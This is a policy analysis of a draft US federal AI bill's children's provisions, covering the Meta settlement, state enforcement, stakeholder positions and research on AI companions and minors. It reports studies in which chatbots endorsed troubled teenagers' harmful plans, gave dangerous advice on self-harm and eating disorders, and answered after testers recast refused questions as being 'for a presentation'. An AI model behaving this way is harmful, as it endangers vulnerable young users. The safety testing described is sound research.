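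Meta settled on 26 August with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) explains that the total would rise to $17.1 billion if other major social media companies adopted comparable protections. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that, on the same day as the settlement, the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal trial.

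*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's terms. Unless a parent changes the settings, users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from them, offer them a non-personalized feed, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. KOSA would give a large platform up to 10 days to answer most reports, and it would require an option to limit time but would not set a number of hours.

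On these points the states obtained more from Meta than Blackburn's bill would require. But the settlement does not bind TikTok, Snapchat or any other company. The daily limit falls to one hour, and the night-time block grows longer, only if other platforms agree to similar terms. If Meta tightened its limits alone, it would risk losing teenagers to apps without them. A federal law avoids this problem by applying to every competitor.

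Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on California's list of states participating in Meta's multistate settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

New Mexico has since won a far larger sum under the same state law as the March verdict, in a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech on Facebook. A jury counted almost 44 million violations, which allowed penalties of about $219 billion. In October the judge reduced this to $25 billion (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The size of a penalty can depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

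### One enforcer or many

The first argument for letting states enforce the draft is the FTC's workload. The agency would have to write safeguards for chatbots, publish guidance for platforms, and police both industries nationwide while continuing its other consumer protection and competition work. It would inevitably pass over some cases, which attorneys general could take up, especially where the harm mattered more to one state than to the nation. Attorneys general can also hire private law firms, as Kentucky did for its case against Character.AI. The firm it hired had a leading role in the opioid and social media lawsuits.

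States can also act when federal officials do not. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and a new administration might give chatbots low priority. If the FTC were the only enforcer, the duty of care could then go unenforced for years.

Speed is a more mixed argument for state enforcement, which seems better at starting cases quickly than at finishing them. Kentucky used existing laws to sue two months before Blackburn released a draft. But the states that sued Meta in 2023 waited almost three years for a settlement, and millions of children kept using the same features during that time.

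The first objection is that enforcers will interpret the same words differently. Under Title I, every attorney general could propose a different meaning of "reasonable care", and state courts could adopt different ones, even though Blackburn promises "one rulebook". A developer might satisfy a judge in Ohio by directing suicidal users to a crisis line, then lose in Oregon because its chatbot had not also ended the conversation. Most developers offer one product nationwide, so they would probably follow the strictest ruling.

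Meta's experience gives this objection some support. The company now has one set of obligations to the states that settled and another under the New Mexico judge's order, and Florida rejected terms that 47 states accepted. But states can also cooperate. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* reports that lawyers for 29 states in the same litigation worked as a single team and changed strategy together mid-trial. Their lawsuit included claims under the federal children's privacy law, so states already help enforce one federal law on children and technology.

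The other main objection is that attorneys general could sue for political reasons. Voters elect most of them, many later run for higher office, and a lawsuit against an unpopular technology company attracts attention. A conservative official might sue for emotional harm because a chatbot affirmed a teenager's gender identity, and a progressive one might make the same claim because another chatbot refused to discuss it.

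Bipartisan coalitions of 40 or more attorneys general have acted on chatbots. This is good evidence that officials of both parties want to protect children from sexual or suicidal conversations. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle contested subjects, because Title I would let a single attorney general who wanted to punish speech about gender identity sue without the agreement of any others.

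Both objections are stronger against a vague duty than against a specific rule. Attorneys general of different parties should usually agree on whether a company checked a user's age, because that is mostly a factual question. They are more likely to disagree on whether a chatbot's design was reasonable, which depends much more on judgment. The draft nevertheless lets states seek damages for breaches of the vague duty in Title I, but only court orders for breaches of the specific rules in Title V.

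Blackburn could reduce the risk while still letting states sue if she copied KOSA's viewpoint clause into Title I and delayed state lawsuits until the FTC had written its minimum safeguards. Attorneys general would then have a common standard to enforce, but children would wait longer for protection. Without a deadline, a slow FTC could block state lawsuits indefinitely.

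## Who supports the provisions, who opposes them, and why

Much of the debate about the draft's children's provisions has focused on other bills and proposals. Many groups took positions on KOSA or the GUARD Act before Blackburn combined them in the draft, and some have since commented only on rival bills or the White House framework. Their arguments apply to the draft where the wording is the same, but a group that supports one of these bills does not necessarily support the whole package.

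### Supporters of strict federal rules

Blackburn's main argument is that technology companies enjoy an exemption no other industry has. In her April article, she listed planes, coffee pots, theme parks and prescriptions as things that companies must make safe. She wrote that social media companies instead designed algorithms, notifications and endless scrolling to addict children, and that AI chatbots have made the problem worse by drawing children into sexual role-play and encouraging suicide. She thinks companies should answer for these designs because they chose them. Mitchell (2026) pointed out in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook* that the White House framework puts the responsibility on parents.

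The comparison fits midnight notifications better than it fits what a chatbot writes, because a company can switch off notifications much as it can fix a faulty heating element. "Exemption" is also too strong a word, since families are already suing chatbot companies under state law.

Supporters include bereaved parents who argue from their own experience. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes a statement from Maurine Molak, who co-founded the parents' group ParentsSOS and whose 16-year-old son David died after relentless online bullying. She called KOSA the "gold standard" for protecting children from social media and said that combining it with AI safeguards would be a "game changer".

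The Institute for Family Studies' *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* gives the fullest defense of the individual titles. Daniel Cochrane and Michael Toscano, who work on technology policy at the pro-family think tank, support Titles III, IV, V and VII. They argue that companies have knowingly offered sexualized companions, citing the Grok chatbot's "spicy mode" and a Meta document that treated sensual conversations with minors as acceptable. They consider a ban fair because they see these as business decisions. They also point out that the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) 91–3 in 2024 and that Title VII largely follows existing state law.

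Supporters of repealing Section 230 favor it partly because they expect the two-year delay to get technology companies to negotiate and to give Congress a deadline for reform. But the draft contains no replacement, so the protection would end if the negotiations failed.

Blackburn's collection names 23 supporters, but only nine of them mentioned children, so it is a poor guide to how many support the children's provisions. Among the nine, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute singled out KOSA and the GUARD Act, and Donna Rice Hughes of Enough Is Enough, an internet safety group, defended the right of officials and private people to sue AI developers. Ten of the 23 represent songwriters, authors, film studios, news publishers or other rights holders, and they mainly praised the protections for creative work. The AI safety group Encode AI praised Blackburn's attention to national security.

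The Institute for Family Studies also cites its own polling, in which voters put protecting children ahead of the AI industry's growth by 9 to 1. Respondents had to choose between those two goals, and the question did not mention AI companions or identity checks, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular title of the draft. In the same article, the institute reports that Americans oppose preemption of state AI laws by 3 to 1. That finding supports leaving state laws in place at least as much as it supports Blackburn's call for a single federal rulebook.

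Blackburn told Mitchell that she expected "additions and subtractions" to the draft, and named the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act as her red lines. Her red lines did not include the repeal of Section 230 or the lawsuits under Title VII, which suggests that she might give them up in negotiations.

### Defenders of state action

Many child advocates and state officials want similar protections but fear that Congress will pass a weak federal law and stop states from passing stronger ones. James Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and apps for families, explained this position two days after Blackburn released her draft. Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) responds to the White House framework, not to the draft. Steyer accepted that Congress could set minimum protections but argued that states move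 much faster and should remain free to add to them.

His organization had clashed with Blackburn over this before. In June 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) opposed a compromise she and Cruz had offered to limit the enforcement of state AI laws. Blackburn soon abandoned it, and the Senate rejected the moratorium.

State attorneys general have made the most detailed case. On 26 May 2026, a group of them wrote to congressional leaders, including Blackburn, to oppose the House's KIDS Act (State Attorneys General, 2026). Forty-four signed the letter, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026). The first four signatories were two Democrats and two Republicans, one of whom was Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Blackburn's state.

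They objected that the KIDS Act would displace conflicting state laws on social media, games, obscenity and chatbots while disclaiming any duty of care. They also found a loophole for chatbots that a company could describe as "incidental" to its platform's main purpose. A social network might use it to argue that the companion chatbot in its app is not covered. Title V of Blackburn's draft has no such exception.

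The letter said that many signers strongly support S. 1748, the Senate version of KOSA, because it has a duty of care and lets states protect children further. The signers also criticized the KIDS Act for stating that it does not require age checks, but the Senate bill does not require them either.

After the Meta settlement, a bipartisan group of 45 attorneys general repeated their support in a letter urging Congress to pass the Senate bill (Jeter, 2026, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*). They argued that the settlement binds only one company for a limited time, while KOSA's duty of care would be lasting and would apply to all social media and gaming platforms (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress*). *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids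 Online* (California Attorney General, 2026) emphasizes that the Senate bill would let states continue their own work.

They praise a duty that only the FTC could enforce, so they seem to care more about keeping their own laws than about enforcing this federal one. Their letters endorse a bill almost identical to Title IV, but they may not accept Titles I, III, V and VII, or the draft as a whole.

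Some people object in principle to federal limits on state action. During an earlier fight over a moratorium, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). In the same week that Blackburn released her draft, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' power to regulate AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

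Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety in the House, shares this position with Democrats. She told Mitchell she would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling" because states respond to parents more quickly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed Blackburn's draft, also published a letter from state lawmakers against the Great American AI Act, a different federal proposal that would block certain state AI laws for three years. The lawmakers wrote that parents were struggling to keep children safe from chatbots that recommend violence and self-harm. Supporting the draft is compatible with defending state AI laws as long as Titles IV and V remain minimum standards that states can exceed.

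### Parental controls and narrower rules

The think tank ITIF supports part of the draft in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*. It thinks KOSA's parental controls and its transparency rules on safeguards, recommendations and advertising would meaningfully protect children. It opposes the duties of care in Titles I and IV, the repeal of Section 230, the companion ban and the age checks.

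ITIF objects that the duties of care don't make clear what companies must do. It argues that a company that can't tell what counts as reasonable will spend money on lawyers instead of safety features, or will remove useful material about addiction and mental health to be safe. It also argues that repealing Section 230 would expose websites to more lawsuits, which they would mostly win on First Amendment grounds but would still have to pay to defend against. ITIF expects some smaller services to close and others to start charging users.

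ITIF argues that a ban on companions would take away their benefits without identifying the harms. A shy teenager, for example, can practice a conversation with a companion or get emotional support without fear of judgment. ITIF also mentions help with schoolwork, but this example is weaker because Title V would still let minors use most tutoring chatbots.

ITIF also warns that the ban would leave the market for child-friendly companions to foreign competitors. But Title V would apply to foreign companies too, so the argument holds only if they ignore the law or earn their money in other countries.

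ITIF wants Congress to require tools that parents can adjust for each child, rather than a ban. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) describes a companion that celebrates an A on a test, which might encourage a child, and one that acts sad when the child does not log in, which might keep the child awake. Parents could allow the first behavior and block the second. These tools preserve more of the benefits than a ban does, but they help least when parents don't know about the app or never open the settings.

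ITIF also wants Congress to handle AI, deepfakes, and children's safety separately. In June 2026 it responded to reports that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to preempt state AI laws in exchange for KOSA and other bills. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) supports preemption but argues that tying it to unfinished bills on children's safety could sabotage the debate on each.

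The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, was harsher. Its *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) attacks the draft as a blueprint for federal control and prefers the White House framework, which would rely on existing regulators. The group also complained that KOSA's duty of care covers "undefined harms", but KOSA lists seven kinds of harm, so the complaint fits Title I better.

Other advocates of light regulation have spoken about federal policy without addressing the draft. In late 2025, Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted national standards instead of 50 sets of state rules. Blackburn had not yet published any bill text, so this does not show that they would accept hers. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the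 midterm elections, argued that only light rules would survive a presidential veto.

The bill in Congress closest to ITIF's approach is the CHATBOT Act, S. 4407, though ITIF's papers on the draft and on parental controls do not endorse it. Its sponsors are Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and those without a family account would stay on the most protective settings. The bill would also ban targeted advertising based on minors' data and order a study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026).

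The CHATBOT Act is stricter than Title V in one respect, because teenagers would need a parent's consent even to use a general assistant for homework. But with that consent, they could apparently also use an AI companion, which Title V would forbid even if their parents agreed.

Curtis and Schiff introduced a second alternative, the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, on 23 June 2026. It would let children use chatbots but regulate their behavior. Companies would have to assess the risks before offering a chatbot to children, prepare for crises such as a child talking about suicide, and pay for yearly independent audits. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban advertising to children and forbid chatbots from imitating emotions to isolate children or make them dependent. A companion chatbot could remain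 on the market if it stopped pleading with children not to leave. The audits and risk assessments would require considerably more of companies than parental controls alone.

### Civil liberties critics

EFF and other digital rights groups object most to making people prove their identity before they can read or speak online. EFF criticized the GUARD Act, not Blackburn's draft, but its objections to the GUARD Act's original wording also apply to Title V of the draft.

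EFF points out that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. Others have the documents but do not want a record linking their name to what they tell a chatbot. EFF also defends parents' right to decide whether their children use these chatbots. A parent deployed in the military might want to set up an AI storyteller for a young child, and another might think a companion helps an isolated teenager. Title V would overrule both parents if the chatbot counted as a companion.

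EFF accepts that some chatbots have behaved badly with vulnerable users, but it prefers targeted enforcement against the companies responsible and privacy laws that protect people of every age. Officials already have powers for such enforcement. The FTC can pursue deceptive claims about AI toys and enforce the children's privacy law, and it is already investigating how AI companies protect minors. This approach would avoid new identity checks, but it would leave a company free to offer companion chatbots to teenagers unless it misled someone or broke another law.

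EFF does not support the parental control bill either. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) criticized the requirement to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. He warned that hackers, or relatives in a family dispute, could get hold of those records. He also noted that the government doesn't require parental permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book.

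*The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, published by the libertarian Reason Foundation, raises some of the same concerns. It argues that the bill would make adults identify themselves and would lock one product design into law. According to Mullin, the bill expressly does not require age verification, so the pressure on adults to identify themselves would come from companies trying to avoid liability. For people who object to identity checks, the CHATBOT Act is therefore only a partial improvement on Title V.

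On the right, Veronika Kyrylenko applies similar arguments directly to the draft in The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control*. She describes a user who uploads an ID to an outside firm, which can then connect that person to the chatbot. Her concern has a basis in the text, because Title V's data rules do not bind such firms. She also notes that section 417 would order a federal study of age verification built into devices or operating systems. The study would not itself require such verification, but it could lead to a requirement.

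Kyrylenko's other main argument is that a duty of care leads to surveillance, because a platform has to watch its users to detect harm and keep watching to prove it complied. The argument is plausible for a chatbot that must recognize a suicidal user, but less convincing for many of KOSA's design features, since a company can turn off autoplay for teenagers without studying what they watch.

She also objects to federal centralization, writing that the framework would sideline state efforts. This is mostly wrong for the children's provisions, because Titles IV and V set minimum standards that states can exceed. She opposes repealing Section 230 because she thinks repeal would hurt small platforms more than large ones. In her article, she endorses none of the five titles and proposes no alternatives.

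*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that free speech groups also objected in June to the possible deal between the White House and Congress, which included federal age verification and KOSA. The ACLU has long opposed KOSA as well. The draft's critics therefore include people who agree on little else, so they could help defeat the bill together but would struggle to write a replacement.

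### Three questions that divide them

The dispute over AI companions depends on how much harm they do. If companions are dangerous for most minors, leaving the decision to parents looks inadequate. If the danger comes from a few features or affects a small group, ITIF's parental controls or the limits in the SAFE KIDS Act could prevent much of it while letting other teenagers keep the benefits.

Even someone convinced that AI companions are harmful could oppose Title V if its age checks miss many children, lock out adults or violate the First Amendment. Another question is whether states should be able to add to the federal protections. Blackburn and the attorneys general want much the same protections in KOSA, but they would probably disagree over a deal that enacted those protections and stopped states from adding more.

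## Whether AI companions harm minors and a ban would help

Tests with simulated teenagers show that AI companions often respond badly to a young person in crisis, and do worse than general assistants such as ChatGPT. It is still unclear whether companions make minors lonelier or more depressed over time, because most studies of real users either surveyed people once or recruited adults. This evidence supports strict safety rules for companions more strongly than it supports Title V's ban for everyone under 18, which might not cover the assistants most teenagers use.

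### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The newest national survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. The research firm SSRS conducted it in March 2026. Two-thirds of the children had used an AI chatbot. Among those who used any kind of AI, 89% had used it for fun, 85% for schoolwork, 40% to practice conversations or social skills, and 37% to discuss their feelings or personal problems.

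The 37% amounts to about a third of all the children surveyed, but it includes any child who even once asked ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend. Only 13% of AI users discussed their feelings with AI at least once a week. When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

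Pew Research Center's figures are lower. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, since a teenager can discuss a problem with a chatbot without thinking of it as emotional support.

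Neither survey counted users of AI companions as the draft defines them, and neither does the much-quoted 2025 figure that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that Common Sense Media asked 1,060 teenagers about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition included ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them that way. Common Sense Media's head of research, Michael Robb, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

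Dedicated companion apps seem to have far fewer young users than general assistants. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, Pew found that 9% of teenagers had ever used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. The total for companion apps could be higher than 9%, since some teenagers use other ones. Even so, most minors who confide in AI probably confide in a general assistant.

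### Tests with simulated teenagers

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison of companions and assistants. One of the researchers posed as a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. He presented each emergency to 15 companions and 10 general assistants, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

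They judged the assistants' replies appropriate in 83% of conversations and the companions' in 22%. The assistants recognized that the teenager needed further help 90% of the time, and the companions 40%. The gap was widest for referrals to a specific source of help, which the assistants gave in 73% of conversations and the companions in 11%.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested whether chatbots would approve of a troubled teenager's bad ideas. He posed as three fictional teenagers, each with two proposals, in conversations with ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. Nine supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's wish to spend a month in her bedroom talking only to AI friends. Three supported a 14-year-old boy's idea of going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. All ten opposed a 16-year-old's plan to try cocaine.

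Clark counted 19 endorsements in 60 attempts, or 32%, although his tables add up to 20. He reported a 58% rate for the two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, while his table gives 67%. Both figures are high, but two apps are a very small sample. He praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position, which probably made them more likely to agree.

Both studies date from 2025, and companies have since released newer models. The studies measured what chatbots wrote, not how it affected readers. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research for the counseling service Crisis Text Line, found no study that had examined real conversations between minors and chatbots about suicide or followed young users to see whether their risk rose or fell.

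Scripted tests could overstate or understate how safe a chatbot is. Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots do worse when a user hints at suicidal thoughts or reveals them gradually, as teenagers often do, so a test with explicit statements may make a chatbot look safer than it is. A test with questions designed to provoke bad answers may make it look less safe than it is, because most teenagers never ask such questions.

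Surveys of teenagers' own experiences don't establish how common harmful replies are. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. But in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, only 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had ever told or shown them anything that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for someone their age. It seems unlikely that encouragement of self-harm is nearly as common as unsuitable replies of all kinds. The surveys asked different questions, and both relied on what young people remembered and were willing to report.

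### Harm from general assistants

General assistants did better than companions in these comparisons, but they can still be dangerous. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT with three fictional 13-year-olds. The group wrote 20 prompts for each one, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders or substance abuse (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). It collected 1,200 replies through ChatGPT's interface for software developers and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. The share was highest for eating disorders, at 66%.

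That result does not necessarily contradict the 83% that the pediatricians found appropriate, because the tests measured different things. Brewster and colleagues examined how a chatbot responds to a teenager who describes an emergency, while the campaign group also asked for dangerous information. When ChatGPT refused, its researchers often got an answer by claiming that the question was for a presentation or a friend, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The same chatbot could offer a crisis line to a girl who says she wants to die and also help her plan a dangerous diet.

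Chatbots also do worse in long conversations. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* describes a test in which chatbots responded well to a single explicit statement about self-harm but lost track as the conversation continued. When a simulated teenager mentioned scars from self-harm, one chatbot recommended products to cover them for swim practice.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats (Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026)). Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some safeguards worked, but that testers could discuss self-harm for an hour without the linked parent receiving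 an alert. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that Common Sense Media now advises people under 18 not to use ChatGPT at all.

This creates a problem for Title V however courts read its definition of a companion. If they read it narrowly, the ban would cover the products with the worst test results but leave minors free to use ChatGPT. More than six times as many teenagers had tried ChatGPT as Character.AI, so ChatGPT could give more harmful replies in total even if it fails less often. If courts read the definition broadly, the ban would cover ChatGPT too, but millions of teenagers would lose a homework tool because of how it handles a small share of conversations.

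### Loneliness, dependence and mood

Minors who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The organization acknowledged it could not tell whether AI use made children lonely or lonely children used more AI. The survey also counted AI summaries in search results as AI use, so the comparison is weak evidence about companions.

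Following the same people over time gives better evidence about whether distress or heavy chatbot use came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of this kind in Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is some evidence against the claim that chatbots cause the distress found among heavy users. But it is a single study, and it measured dependence on AI in general. A companion could also harm a depressed teenager in ways the study would not detect, for example by encouraging her to stay away from her friends.

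An experiment with minors helps explain why troubled teenagers might become attached. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote like a friend, saying it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

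On a five-point scale, the children rated their emotional closeness to the friendly chatbot at 3.62 and to the neutral one at 2.83. They also trusted the friendly one more. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the neutral one or liked both. These results show that a chatbot's style can make minors feel closer to it, and that the friendly style appeals most to children who may be most at risk. But the children only read conversations instead of talking to a chatbot themselves, so the study doesn't establish that the closeness harms them.

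The longer experiments have been done with adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. A companion might therefore ease someone's loneliness for an evening without making them less lonely in general.

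*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on human-like chatbots, describes a randomized trial lasting several weeks. Some participants felt better, while heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to become lonelier and more reliant on the chatbot. Because participants could choose how much to talk, the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

Support from other people may affect which outcome is more likely. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely in one respect, but they also became more anxious about social contact, which predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from people in their lives got more of the benefit and less of the anxiety. If the same is true of younger teenagers, companions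 would be least helpful to those who have nobody else to talk to, the group that ITIF and other critics of the ban most hope they will help.

### Benefits for minors

Most of the evidence that companions benefit minors comes from young people's own accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described companions as a source of comfort, a place to explore their identity, and a way to rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, so the study shows the range of experiences but not how common each one is.

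Many young users treat companion apps as entertainment. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, found that they used it for fun, to learn about themselves and for emotional relief. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), the researchers argued that Character.AI's restrictions on minors had also ended creative and playful uses. Title V would bar a 15-year-old from the app whether they write an adventure story with an invented pirate or talk to a virtual boyfriend for six hours a night.

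In the survey, 40% of young AI users had practiced conversations or social skills with AI, which also lends some support to ITIF's argument that companions can help shy teenagers. But the survey had no question about whether the practice made real conversations easier. Nobody seems to have tested this with companions and minors, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

### What happened when Character.AI restricted minors

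Character.AI has already tried something close to Title V's ban. On 29 October 2025, facing several lawsuits, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then began cutting off their access in late November.

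Some teenagers took the change badly. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Before the change, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley had warned that minors might be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost a companion too quickly, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The grief is evidence for both sides, because it shows that losing a companion can hurt and that some minors had become deeply attached to a commercial product.

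The restriction was also easy to evade. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that weak enforcement let users sign up with a false age, and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still got in. In Clark's earlier tests, the companion and role-play chatbots asked him to confirm that he was 18, then readily talked to the characters he played, who said they were 14, 15 or 16.

It is unclear how many teenagers moved to other companions, switched to ChatGPT or stopped. In Common Sense Media's survey four months later, Character.AI was not among the AI tools children most often named as their favorite, but it may never have been the main tool for many of them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the restriction, while others questioned how the company would verify ages and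 whether the change would address harm from chatbots more broadly.

Title V would close some of these gaps, because it would apply to every company and require stricter age checks. A teenager who lost one companion could not legally sign up for another. She could still look for a foreign app that ignored American law, or ask a general assistant to play the same character. The assistant would probably be safer than the companion in a crisis, so if most teenagers switched to assistants, the ban might reduce harm without ending their emotional use of AI.

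Under the draft, minors could lose their AI companions more suddenly than they did at Character.AI. Title V does not require companies to warn minors, reduce their hours gradually or direct them to other support before freezing their accounts. Blackburn could add a short wind-down period without weakening the ban.

### A ban compared with narrower rules

The main alternatives to a ban are limits on particular features, rules for handling a crisis, and parental controls. Each would address a different part of the problem.

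| Measure | What it would do best | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on companions for minors | Prevent attachment to companions, including harms that nobody has identified yet | General assistants, and minors who get past the age check |
| Limits on features | Reduce attachment while keeping other uses | Harmful answers that have nothing to do with attachment |
| Crisis rules | Help suicidal users of any age on any chatbot | Slow effects such as isolation and dependence |
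| Parental controls | Adapt limits to each child | Children whose parents don't know about the chatbot or don't use the controls |

The tests most directly support rules on how companions respond to a crisis. General assistants handled emergencies far better than companions did, so better performance is clearly possible and a law could require it. Nagata and colleagues recommend minimum standards, such as detecting a crisis and referring the user to mental health services. They argue that regulation should not depend on age limits alone, because minors may get around age checks. ITIF also wants lawmakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

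However, a suicidal teenager needs much more than a phone number. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Schleider and Morris (2026) argue in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* that chatbots should do more than refuse to talk or provide a number, and should lead young people towards evidence-based support. A rule that required only a hotline message might let companies comply without helping many users.

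The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support to limits on features. It suggests that a company could reduce emotional closeness by removing phrases such as "I'm always here to listen" and making the companion's tone more neutral. Unlike a ban on companions, these limits, or those in the SAFE KIDS Act, would let a teenager keep writing stories with a fictional character.

Reminders that the chatbot is not human may do less. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief, so Title V's notice every 30 minutes may not do much for someone who is already attached. The children in Kim's experiment were reading about an unfamiliar chatbot, so a neutral style might be better at preventing attachment than ending it.

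Surveys support the concern that parents may know too little to use parental controls well. Pew found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely, and most of those who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had not told a trusted adult. The test of ChatGPT for Teens shows that a control can fail even when a parent has set it up correctly.

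ITIF proposes making parental controls easier to use by letting parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that signal and block the user. This would spare adults from identity checks, but it would not protect a teenager who used a friend's phone.

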